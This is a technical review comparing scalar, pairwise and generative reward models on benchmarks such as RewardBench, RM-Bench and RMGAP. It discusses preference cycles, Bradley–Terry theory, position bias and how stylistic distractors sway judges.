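STaR-DPO's results on RewardBench come from a majority vote over 32 attempts. A plain GenRM gains little from voting because it writes no reasoning that could vary between attempts. After training on UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO misjudged about 21% of RewardBench pairs in a single attempt, no better than GenRM. Its three-point lead in that experiment therefore seems to come from the voting.

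Voting explains less of the result after training on UltraInteract. It reduced STaR-DPO's error rate on all of RewardBench by about five points, but STaR-DPO and GenRM differed by 16 points on the reasoning pairs. Most of that gap probably comes from STaR-DPO's reasoning or the way it learned to reason.

How a model learns to reason makes a large difference. Mahan and colleagues trained another version, the Rationalizer, on explanations from a model that had been told which response was better. It too reads both responses and writes a comparison before its verdict. They trained both versions on UltraInteract in three rounds and measured the error rate after each one, in percent:

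| Round | STaR-DPO, UltraInteract | STaR-DPO, RewardBench | Rationalizer, UltraInteract | Rationalizer, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 14.9 | 31.4 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 20.1 | 11.5 | 38.6 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 9.2 | 41.8 |

The Rationalizer and STaR-DPO improved at about the same pace on UltraInteract, but the Rationalizer got worse on RewardBench with every round. Someone who tested only on held-out UltraInteract pairs would have chosen the Rationalizer after round three, even though it got twice as many RewardBench pairs wrong as STaR-DPO.

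Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations were the problem, because the model would not have written them itself. It could imitate them on familiar pairs, but on new pairs its explanations differed from those it had seen in training. Their results with other sources of reasoning are mixed. One model that started with explanations from GPT-4 was wrong on 30.4% of RewardBench pairs, and two further rounds of training on its own reasoning reduced this to 21.7%, as the hypothesis predicts. But for a model that started with explanations from a larger Llama, the error rate rose from 22.9% to 36.6% over the same two rounds.

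A simpler explanation for the Rationalizer's result may be the learning rate, which Mahan and colleagues set 20 times higher than for STaR-DPO. A high learning rate can make a model lose abilities it had before training.

#### The same model with one response and with two

*PaTaRM* contains a cleaner test of what a second response adds. The model writes scoring criteria suited to the prompt, then scores a response against them. Its developers trained it on pairs, rewarding it for scoring the preferred response higher, but it read one response at a time. They then gave it both responses together, without further training, and asked which was better.

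The weights are identical in the two settings, and the model writes out its reasoning in both. Error rates fell in every overall comparison, shown here in percent and averaged over four runs:

| Test | Model size | One at a time | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 8B | 15.7 | 13.0 |
| RewardBench | 14B | 12.8 | 10.3 |
| RM-Bench | 8B | 21.3 | 18.1 |
| RM-Bench | 14B | 19.7 | 17.2 |

The improvement is 2.5 to 3.2 points, while the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.5. On RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model's error rate fell from about 12% or 13% (two tables in the paper disagree) to 4.9%, close to the drop Dong and colleagues found between their scalar and pairwise models. This suggests that seeing both solutions helps with maths and code, and that the output layer did not cause the whole gap between Dong and colleagues' models.

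On RM-Bench's safety pairs, by contrast, both models made more errors when they read the two responses together rather than separately. The 8-billion-parameter model's error rate rose from 11.9% to 14.6%, and the larger model's rose from 10.7% to 12.3%. Whether a response is safe depends mostly on the request and the response itself, so a second response may add little and could be a distraction.

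As with the J1 judges, some of the improvement could come from ties, which are possible only when the model scores the responses separately. PaTaRM's scores include decimals, which should make ties less common.

### RM-Bench and the effect of style

RM-Bench has about 1,300 pairs and varies the style of the responses while keeping their content the same. In an easy pair, the correct response is more elaborate, with more detail or formatting. In a medium pair the styles match, and in a hard pair the incorrect response is more elaborate. A model that rewards elaborate style will therefore do well on easy pairs and badly on hard ones.

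The developers of PaTaRM also trained ordinary scalar models from the same Qwen3 base models and on the same preference pairs. Both kinds read one response at a time here. The table gives their error rates in percent, along with those of the untrained base models as prompted judges:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Qwen3 8B | 21.9 | 29.0 | 20.5 | 37.2 |
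| Scalar 8B | 13.7 | 29.7 | 15.4 | 43.8 |
| PaTaRM 8B | 15.7 | 21.3 | 17.2 | 25.3 |
| Prompted Qwen3 14B | 18.1 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 35.1 |
| Scalar 14B | 10.1 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 43.8 |
| PaTaRM 14B | 12.8 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 27.0 |

The scalar models are the most accurate on RewardBench and the least accurate on RM-Bench. Compared with the prompted base models, they make fewer mistakes on easy pairs and more on hard ones. Training on preference data seems to have made them give higher scores to an elaborate style, so they are more accurate when the better response has that style than when the worse one does.

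PaTaRM beats the scalar models on RM-Bench by 8.4 points with the smaller model and 9.4 with the larger one, even though it also reads each response separately. Letting it read the responses together reduced its error rate by only about three more points. On this benchmark, then, replacing a numerical head with written criteria and reasoning made more difference than letting the model read both responses together.

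Some of PaTaRM's advantage may come from its training rather than its output. Before reinforcement learning, it trained on evaluations written by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The scalar models had the same preference pairs but couldn't learn from those evaluations.

There is less evidence on plain pairwise models. The PaTaRM paper includes one that generates a verdict, and its RewardBench error rate was between 12.8% and 13.5% late in training. The smaller scalar model's error rate was about the same, at 13.7%, but the paper doesn't give the pairwise model's size alongside the result or test it on RM-Bench. So a scalar model's weakness on hard RM-Bench pairs is not yet evidence that a plain pairwise model would do better on them.

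RewardBench may also no longer be a new source for some models. Two Skywork-Reward models, which are scalar models trained on a large public collection of pairs, have error rates of 6.2% and 7.5% on RewardBench, but 32.7% and 29.9% on RM-Bench. The PaTaRM paper marks their RewardBench results as possibly contaminated, meaning that the training data may have included test material. The paper's own models were trained on a filtered part of the Skywork collection, so their RewardBench scores might have the same problem, which would affect both the scalar models and PaTaRM.

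### New prompts, new responses and harder pairs

A worse result on a new benchmark may come from unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar responses or harder pairs, and the score alone doesn't show which.

RM-Bench uses the same prompts at all three difficulty levels and changes only the style of the responses. Unfamiliar prompts therefore can't explain why the smaller scalar model's error rate rises from 15.4% on easy pairs to 43.8% on hard ones. This agrees with the translation experiment by LeVine and colleagues, in which changing the responses hurt a scalar model's performance more than changing the prompts did.

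A new source can be easier than the old one. The pairwise model that Xu and colleagues trained was wrong on 19.9% of its validation pairs, 12.3% of RewardBench pairs and 31.3% of RM-Bench pairs. Yet its measure of unfamiliarity was higher on both benchmarks than on the validation data. GenRM's error rate was also lower on RewardBench (21.1%) than on UltraFeedback (26–27%).

One likely reason is label quality. Labels in ordinary preference data are often debatable, while many RewardBench pairs contain a response with a definite fault, such as a bug in the code. Those pairs can be easier to judge correctly even if they are unlike the model's training data.

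The change in a single model's accuracy between an in-distribution test and a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well it generalises. Comparing two designs on the same pairs is more informative, because both face the same prompts and the same faults. But a benchmark where many of the faults are obvious could still hide a difference that would appear on closer pairs. Chat is an example, since both of Dong and colleagues' models were right at least 98% of the time there.

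### A 2026 test of varied preferences

Newer benchmarks haven't settled the question, partly because they don't always measure the same thing. In most of RewardBench 2 (2025), a model has to pick the one good response out of four. Random choices would be wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% for pairs, so its scores aren't comparable with error rates on pairs.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, do report results on pairs. Their benchmark tests whether a model can adapt to what a particular user wants. They took 1,097 questions and had language models write four responses to each, varying in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. They then had models write, for each response, a new prompt that made it the right choice. For example, when the question is what armed robbery is, a short, formal definition suits someone drafting legal documents, while a long, casual explanation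 suits someone running a workshop for teenagers.

A model that always prefers the most thorough response would fail this test, because the same response is right for one prompt and wrong for another. Quality control removed incorrect maths and code, so the reasoning pairs also differ in style rather than correctness.

Zhou and Li tested 24 models and scoring methods. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate, with an error rate of 30.0%. A prompted judge with 235 billion parameters, which read all four responses and ranked them, came second at 30.2%. None of the 24 was a trained pairwise preference model, so this result doesn't show that the scalar model would beat one.

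The near tie does show that a small scalar model with suitable training can match a much larger general model that sees the alternatives. But the results differed by subject. The scalar model made fewer mistakes on chat, writing and safety and more on reasoning, where it was wrong on 34.2% of pairs and the prompted judge on 29.4%. Seeing the responses together might have helped the judge with reasoning here too, though not by exposing an error when both solutions are correct. The judge's much larger size could also explain its lead on reasoning.

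Some of the prompted judges shared a base model, which makes it easier to see how the form of output affects accuracy. Zhou and Li used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without training it as a reward model. When it read one response and they took the probability of the answer "YES" as its score, it was wrong on 33.2% of pairs. It was wrong on 41.8% when it ranked all four responses together, and on 56.2% when it read one response and wrote a score from 1 to 10.

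The two methods that read one response at a time gave the best and worst results, with ranking in between. Ties are probably part of the reason. Zhou and Li count a pair as correct only if the right response gets a strictly higher score, and a model that writes its scores as whole numbers will often give both responses the same score. These ties can push the error rate above 50% even if the model doesn't prefer the wrong response more often than the right one.

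For RMGAP, Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways with the same meaning and checked whether a model ranked the four responses identically each time. The best scalar model did so for 58% of prompts, and the 235-billion-parameter judge for only 16%. However, Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before each of the judge's rankings, so some of its inconsistency may come from the order of the responses rather than the wording of the prompt.

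## Which mistakes come from giving each response a single score?

If preferences among three responses form a cycle, a scalar reward model will get at least one of the three pairs wrong, however much data it trains on. No other mistake follows from the single score alone, and cycles probably account for only a small part of scalar models' errors. Scalar models may also miss small differences between responses because they process each response separately, but the experiments so far don't isolate that effect.

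### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose the labels mark A as better than B, B as better than C, and C as better than A. To match all three, a scalar model would need scores with $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$. The first two inequalities imply $r(A) > r(C)$, which contradicts the third, so the model gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. A pairwise model has a separate output for each pair and can get all three right.

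Labels like these can come from people who are each perfectly consistent. Here three annotators rank the same responses, and the majority decides each pair:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A | B | C |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by two to one. Voting theory calls this cycle the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no pair is tied, scores can match every majority choice exactly when there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority choices put the responses in a single order, and any scores that follow that order will match them.

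They also prove that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Take a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and a chain of wins runs from C through other responses back to A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a shorter cycle, and repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

Bradley–Terry training on an evenly balanced cycle does worse than the best possible ranking. The three score gaps around the cycle always add up to zero, so one can grow only if another shrinks, and the loss is smallest when all three scores are equal. Equal scores give no basis for choosing, so the model would be wrong half the time, compared with a third of the time for the best ranking.

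### A model that can represent cycles

The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose, still reads each response separately, but it outputs a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. In the smallest version, each response $i$ gets two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and the score for response $i$ over response $j$ is

$$s(i, j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

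The probability that response $i$ is better than response $j$ is $\sigma(s(i,j))$. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of $s$, a property called antisymmetry, so the model has no position bias and doesn't need to average over both orders. If $b$ is 1 for every response and $a$ is the scalar score $r$, then $s(i,j)$ becomes $r_i - r_j$, which gives the Bradley–Terry model.

When $b$ can vary, the model can represent a cycle. For example, A could be $(1, 0)$, B $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are spaced evenly around a circle. Then $s(A,B)$, $s(B,C)$ and $s(C,A)$ are all 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. Larger versions use several pairs of numbers per response and add up the results, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough numbers, the model can represent any antisymmetric table of scores.

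To test this, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The four resulting datasets had 216 to 363 instances each. They trained both designs from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The General Preference Model made no errors on any of the four datasets, while the scalar model's error rates were 37.1%, 37.6%, 38.4% and 50.0%.

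The scalar model did no better than random guessing on just one of the four datasets, although the paper describes it that way in general. On the other three, its error rate was within about five percentage points of 33.3%, the lowest any scalar model can achieve when a test contains all three pairs of every cycle.

The test used new pairs, but they came from the training dataset, and both models had made 50 passes through that data. The test therefore shows that the General Preference Model can learn cycles, but not that it can predict them on unfamiliar prompts. The cycles exist only because the criterion changes from one pair to the next. An annotator who always gave the four ratings the same weights would give each response one total, and totals can't form a cycle.

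#### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues also trained both designs on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. These are the error rates in percent, using the vector size with the best average for each base model:

| Category | Scalar, 2B | General Preference Model, 2B | Scalar, 8B | General Preference Model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 32.7 | 20.4 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
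| Chat Hard | 36.6 | 24.3 | 14.3 | 12.5 |
| Safety | 14.3 | 14.7 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 17.0 | 11.4 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Average | 25.2 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

The ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain these gains, because a cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt and each RewardBench comparison has only two. The scalar baseline may instead have been weak on chat, since the scalar model that Dong and colleagues trained from a similar 8-billion-parameter base got only 0.6% of the Chat pairs wrong.

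The General Preference Model's accuracy also depends on scaling its vectors to a fixed length. Without that scaling, and with the rest of the design unchanged, the 8-billion-parameter version had an average error rate of 9.2% to 9.8%, about the same as the scalar model.

The advantage largely disappeared when another team repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same two base models and a version of the same training data. With the 8-billion-parameter base model, the scalar model scored 70.1, and two sizes of the General Preference Model scored 70.1 and 69.7 (higher is better). With the 2-billion-parameter base model, the scalar model scored 55.9, and the General Preference Models scored 55.3 and 56.4.

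Huang and colleagues also prove that the General Preference Model can't always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per response, $i$ beats exactly those responses whose vectors lie less than half a turn ahead of its own. The members of the cycle would all have to fit in that half-circle, but responses within a half-circle have a consistent order, so they can't form a cycle. Using more numbers per response allows more combinations, but for any fixed number there is some cycle for which the model fails.

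The proposed solution is a hybrid that adds an ordinary scalar score difference to the General Preference Model's score. The best versions scored 71.0 and 57.6 on RewardBench 2, about one point above the best of the other models. But small design changes had effects of a similar size. Removing the fixed vector length lowered one 8-billion-parameter hybrid's score by 1.0 point and raised another's by 0.6. The gain is therefore weak evidence that real preference data contains many cycles.

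### How common are cycles?

Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the populations had cyclic majorities. They prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that annotators' rankings are random, with limits on how much more popular one response can be than another.

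A large group of responses can contain at least one cycle even when most sets of three have none. If three annotators each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) give a cycle. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so about seven of those sets would be cyclic on average. Annotators who broadly agree about quality should produce fewer cycles.

Neither the simulation nor the proof uses real judgements of language models' answers. Zhang and colleagues use several UltraFeedback examples to argue that cycles can occur even when the criteria stay the same, but there are too few examples to estimate how often this happens.

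If every annotator is consistent, each one agrees with at most two of the three majority choices in a cycle, so the three majorities can't average more than two-thirds. Cycles matter most when all three majorities are exactly two-thirds. If each test label then comes from one random annotator, a pairwise model that always sides with the majority is wrong on 33.3% of labels. The best scalar model is wrong on 44.4%, because it sides with the minority on one of the three pairs.

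Giving each response a single score can therefore lower accuracy on cyclic sets by at most 11.1 percentage points. If 6% of all sets were cyclic, the pairwise model's overall advantage would be at most 0.7 points. Cycles could explain a two-point advantage on in-distribution data only if 18% of sets were cyclic, all of them at full strength. The reduction could be larger if individual annotators systematically contradict themselves.

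Many training sets can't contain a cycle. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a typical dataset compares each response with only one other. Some set of scores will then match every label. Single scores could still cause mistakes if people's preferences between general types of response form a cycle across many similar prompts.

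### Judging a response without seeing the alternative

Even when preferences have a consistent order, that order may be harder for a scalar model to learn than for a pairwise model. For example, two 20-step proofs might be identical except for a sign error in step 14 of one of them. A scalar model has to detect the error while processing that proof alone, retain the information until the last token, and turn it into a lower score. A pairwise model can compare the two versions of step 14 and only has to identify the correct one.

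Unlike the cycle, this mistake can be avoided with a single score, because a scalar model that checked every step correctly would score the flawed proof lower. The hypothesis is that real models check the steps less reliably when the alternative isn't in their input.

Similarity between two responses could also help a scalar model rank them, because its errors on the two scores should be correlated. Suppose two proofs share almost all their text, and the correct one deserves a score 0.2 higher. If the model's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, it picks the wrong proof 39% of the time. But whatever makes the model overrate one proof should also make it overrate the other. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, it would pick the wrong proof only 19% of the time.

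Dong and colleagues found that their pairwise model had a lower error rate on reasoning questions, which fits the hypothesis. PaTaRM's improvement when the same weights processed both responses also fits it, but the maths results of Feng and colleagues count against it. All of these experiments measured how often models chose wrongly, so they don't show whether a scalar model had detected the faulty step and then lost that information.

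The General Preference Model offers some indirect evidence, because it gives each response a vector instead of a single number but still processes each response without the other as input. If using a single number were the main problem, the extra numbers should improve accuracy on reasoning. They did in the 2-billion-parameter models of Zhang and colleagues, where the error rate on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 17.0% to between 11.4% and 15.2%, depending on the vector size. With 8 billion parameters, the error rate rose from 3.5% to between 3.6% and 5.2%. In the larger models that Huang and colleagues trained, the maths score fell from 64.5 to 62.3 or 57.9. So the size of the output probably didn't limit the larger models' accuracy on reasoning.

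A direct test would use pairs of responses that differ in only one step and vary the amount of identical text around it. If the hypothesis is right, the scalar model's error rate should rise faster than the pairwise model's as the identical text gets longer.

### Scores with no fixed zero

A scalar model's scores have no fixed zero, and the shift can differ between prompts, because any prompt-dependent constant $c(x)$ cancels from the probability for a pair:

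$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

The constant $c(x)$ never changes which of two responses to the same prompt the model chooses, but it becomes a problem when someone compares scores across prompts. Suppose a developer keeps only responses that score above 2 as training examples. A mediocre answer to one prompt may pass because $c(x)$ is high for that prompt, while an excellent answer to another prompt fails.

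Giving each response a single score also complicates estimates of uncertainty. A common approach is to train several models and treat the spread of their outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Say three scalar models give response A scores of 1.2, 4.2 and −0.8, and give response B scores of 0.4, 3.4 and −1.6. The scores for each response vary widely, but all three models put A ahead by exactly 0.8. The spread comes entirely from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. Measuring the spread of the score gaps avoids this problem, but a gap describes a pair rather than a single response. A pairwise model's output already describes a pair, and its zero is fixed because $s = 0$ always means a probability of 0.5.

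Comparisons between responses to different prompts would determine the constants, because the difference in scores then includes $c(x_1) - c(x_2)$, which cancels only if the two constants are equal. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory allows comparisons across prompts, and that mixing prompts can make the labels more accurate. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. In one of their worked examples, doubling the spread in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. However, people may find it strange to compare answers to unrelated prompts, such as a recipe and a proof.

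### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues also give a broader defence of scalar models. To choose the best response, a model only has to put the responses in the right order, and its probabilities can be wrong. They call this order consistency. If $r$ is the true score and $\hat r$ the learned one, it requires

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

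for every pair. If three responses have true scores of 1, 2 and 4, a model that scores them 0.1, 0.2 and 9 gets the probabilities badly wrong but makes every choice correctly.

On this view, Bradley–Terry training is one option among several. Sun and colleagues propose splitting up the pairs and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each response won its comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained their scalar model similarly, with "Good" and "Bad" labels. Labelling responses individually seems less odd if the score represents a response's chance of beating another response chosen at random, rather than an absolute judgement of quality.

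This defence answers the objection that Bradley–Terry probabilities may be inaccurate, but not the objection from cycles, because it assumes that every response has a true score, and a cycle has no correct order to preserve. The theorem connecting agreement with noisy labels to the true order also needs conditions that the models in these comparisons don't meet. With both of its error parameters set to 0.05, it would require a model to agree with 99.75% of the labels, and would still guarantee the correct order for at most 75% of pairs.

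Forcing preferences into a consistent ranking can also help when labels are noisy. Suppose ten people label each pair of three responses. Eight prefer A to B and eight prefer B to C, but only four prefer A to C. A model that fits each pair separately would give C a 0.60 probability of beating A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores use all thirty labels together and give A a 0.63 probability of beating C.

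The scalar model is right to rank A above C if the four out of ten was a fluke, and wrong if most people really do prefer C to A. Single scores can't represent a cycle, so the model treats every cycle as noise. This improves its accuracy where apparent cycles are mostly labelling errors and reduces it where they are real. A trained pairwise model falls somewhere between treating every cycle as noise and reproducing every one, because it also learns patterns across many pairs rather than fitting each pair separately.

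### What training recovers when the Bradley–Terry assumption fails

When no set of scores can reproduce people's preferences, training still produces scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which ones. Let $p$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. They show that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average, over the pairs in the data, of

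$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\big\|\, \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probability is from the true one. The result is the closest fit that a single score per response allows.

The fit averages over the pairs in the data, so it depends on which pairs the annotators compared most often. In the earlier cycle, where each majority is two-thirds, the closest fit gives all three responses the same score if annotators compare each pair equally often. If A–B and B–C comparisons are ten times as common as C–A comparisons, the closest fit ranks the responses A, B, C. Any ranking gets at least one pair in the cycle wrong, and this one gets the pair with the least data wrong. It gives A a 74% chance of beating C, although two-thirds of people prefer C.

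Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial preferences among 16 items. They trained small networks on preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model and on altered preferences that don't, with the same best-fitting scores for both. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. As the amount of data increased, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that fit the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that didn't, because even the best-fitting scores can't fully represent them. These figures measure errors in probability, not how many choices were wrong.

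They also identify a way of collecting data that makes the assumption hold. If, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources, a Bradley–Terry score exists. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the "preferred" source to its probability under the "rejected" source.

Editing a bad response to make a good one breaks that independence, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may then fit poorly. The two proofs that differ only in step 14 are an example. A model that fits poorly can still choose correctly, however. If the corrected proof is always preferred, any model that scores it higher will choose correctly, whatever probability it assigns to that preference.

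One experiment on real text shows how high the error rate can be even when a single score could be perfect. Scalar models were each trained on 10,000 pairs from one of four preference datasets, then tested on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, had relabelled the test pairs, so its scores would match every label and the labels couldn't contain a cycle. The model trained on UltraFeedback was still wrong on 17.8% of pairs, and those trained on the other datasets were wrong on 21.6% to 26.0%. Each had only one trainable layer on top of a frozen language model, and training the whole model would probably reduce the errors. Because the test labels followed a single score, the errors must come from the training data and the limits of that layer.

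## Which mistakes come from reading two responses together?

A pairwise model can change its choice when the two responses swap places, a mistake a scalar model can't make. Seeing two responses together can also make a difference in style outweigh a real fault, and a judge's separate choices can form cycles that aren't in the labels. Most of the evidence on style, repeated judgements and cycles comes from prompted judges, but several teams have measured position bias in trained pairwise models, and it is large in some of them.

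### Where position bias comes from

If every training record lists the preferred response first, a model can reach a loss near zero by always choosing the first response. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) warns that the usual loss can produce this bias, and its remedy is to randomise the order during training.

The base model may already favour a response for its position before training starts. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) tested general models as judges on RewardBench and found that position bias affected as many as 48% of the pairs. Larger models were less biased, but position still affected up to 10% of pairs on average. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, notes that the bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality.

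Xu, Zuo and colleagues trained Pairwise-RL on both orders of every pair, with both orders in the same batch. They penalised the squared difference between the two probabilities for the same response. If response A gets 0.62 when it comes first and 0.48 when it comes second, the penalty is 0.14², or about 0.02. They gave this penalty a weight of only 0.1, to preserve some difference between the positions. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their reasoning judge an extra reward only if it picked the right response in both orders.

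*Writing-Zero* (2025) tracked this bias during training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, its pairwise model tended to favour the second response. Reinforcement learning then brought the first response's share of wins close to 50%. A model with an even split can still be heavily biased, because it could get that split by always picking the first response on half of the prompts and the second on the other half.

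### How much bias remains after training

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several trained judges with the responses in different orders. The table compares some of its results on instruction following with those for Pairwise-RL. All figures are error rates in percent:

| Trained pairwise model | Test | One order | Other order |
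|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-RL | Data like its training data | 31.7 | 31.6 |
| Pairwise-RL | Prompts from a new source | 25.6 | 29.5 |
| RM-R1-7B, Qwen version | InfoBench | 18.2 | 30.1 |
| RM-R1-7B, DeepSeek version | FollowBench | 21.0 | 30.3 |
| RRM-7B | PPE-IFEval | 24.2 | 70.4 |

The pairwise model in Pairwise-RL was equally accurate in both response orders on familiar data, but on new prompts its error rate was 25.6% in one order and 29.5% in the other. The scalar model's error rate on new prompts was 29.1%, so the pairwise model was clearly better in one order and slightly worse in the other. Averaging the pairwise model's outputs across both orders gave an error rate of 25.6%, the same as the better order alone.

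RRM-7B's accuracy on PPE-IFEval changed by at least 46 percentage points, so it must have changed its choice on at least 46% of the pairs. If the two accuracy figures come from opposite orders of every pair, ordering each pair randomly would give an error rate of about 47%, close to chance. The paper highlights these extreme cases to show that its own model is more stable.

Position bias also affects trained models that judge video. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, reversed its preference on 29.9% of the pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another when the two videos swapped places.

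### What order averaging can fix

Averaging a model's raw outputs over both orders completely removes a constant position bias. Suppose the raw output should favour response A by 0.4, but whichever response comes first gains 0.6. With A first, the output in A's favour is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, which gives A a probability of 0.73. With B first, it is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which gives A a probability of 0.45, so B wins. The mean of the two outputs is 0.4, the value without the bias.

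Averaging the two orders is less reliable when the position bias is strong. Suppose A should lead by only 0.1 and coming first adds 3.0. A's probability is then 0.96 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, which average to 0.50. The mean of the raw outputs is still 0.1, but only if the bias is exactly the same in both orders. If B gains 3.4 from coming first while A gains 3.0, the mean becomes −0.1 and B wins. With the smaller bias, a proportional change from 0.6 to 0.68 would only reduce A's lead from 0.4 to 0.36.

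Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this with GPT-3.5-Turbo as a prompted judge. When they showed each pair in a random order, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, which made it look confident. When they averaged over both orders, the probabilities peaked sharply at 0.5. GPT-4-Turbo had a weaker position bias and kept a clear preference on many more pairs. Averaging stopped GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias from deciding the result, but it couldn't show which response was better when the model hadn't judged quality in either order.

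### Adding a distracting style

Averaging over both orders doesn't help when a judge favours the wrong response in both. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features, which they call distractors, could cause this. The distractors were an assertive tone, long and complex wording (prolixity), and a flattering or overly agreeable tone (sycophancy).

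Their judges were four general models, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In pairwise mode, a judge read both responses and chose A, B or a tie. The researchers combined its outputs for the two orders of the responses. In absolute mode, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 7. None of the judges had preference training for this task.

One experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models. The researchers recorded which answer the judge preferred in each pair. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to include one of three distractors, with instructions to keep its facts and figures unchanged even if they were wrong. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Pairwise choices flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with about 9% for choices based on absolute scores. The average pairwise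 flip rate was similar for all three distractors, between 34.9% and 35.5%.

A flip isn't necessarily an error. The judge's first choice may have been wrong, and a reader could reasonably prefer a clearer or more polite answer to an open-ended question. The experiment also didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have shown how often rewording alone changes the choice.

Their other dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, avoids most of this ambiguity because a program can check the answers. It has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions. In one prompt, the question is how to pay taxes, and the response must have exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and some bullet points. The researchers told the judges to consider only the formatting. When both responses followed every instruction and one had a distractor, the pairwise judges still tended to pick a winner, often the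 response with the distractor.

They also wrote weaker responses that broke one, two or all three instructions, so preferring one of these was clearly a mistake. Both methods usually identified the better response when the weaker one wasn't made more assertive. A more assertive tone sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, especially when the weaker response broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed the accuracy of absolute scores.

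### Why a second response might make style matter more

Tripathi and colleagues argue that direct comparison amplifies small, often unimportant differences. If two responses are equally correct but one sounds more confident, tone is the most visible difference between them and can decide the comparison.

Style can also raise a response's score when it is judged separately, so a bias toward style can't fully explain why pairwise judges would make more mistakes. Suppose the better response leads by 0.5 on quality and the weaker one has a more assertive tone. If the tone adds 0.3 to the weaker response's separate score, the better one still wins, but it loses if the tone is worth 0.8 when the judge sees both responses. Pairwise judges would make more mistakes of this kind only if seeing the two styles together increased the weight of style relative to quality.

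Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, provide evidence that this can happen. They tested prompted judges on LLMBar-Adversarial, which has 319 pairs where the worse response looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. They also used RewardBench's chat pairs, which are more ordinary. The error rates, in percent, are:

| Judge | LLMBar, separately | LLMBar, together | Chat, separately | Chat, together |
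|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 47.7 | 64.0 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0 | 32.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
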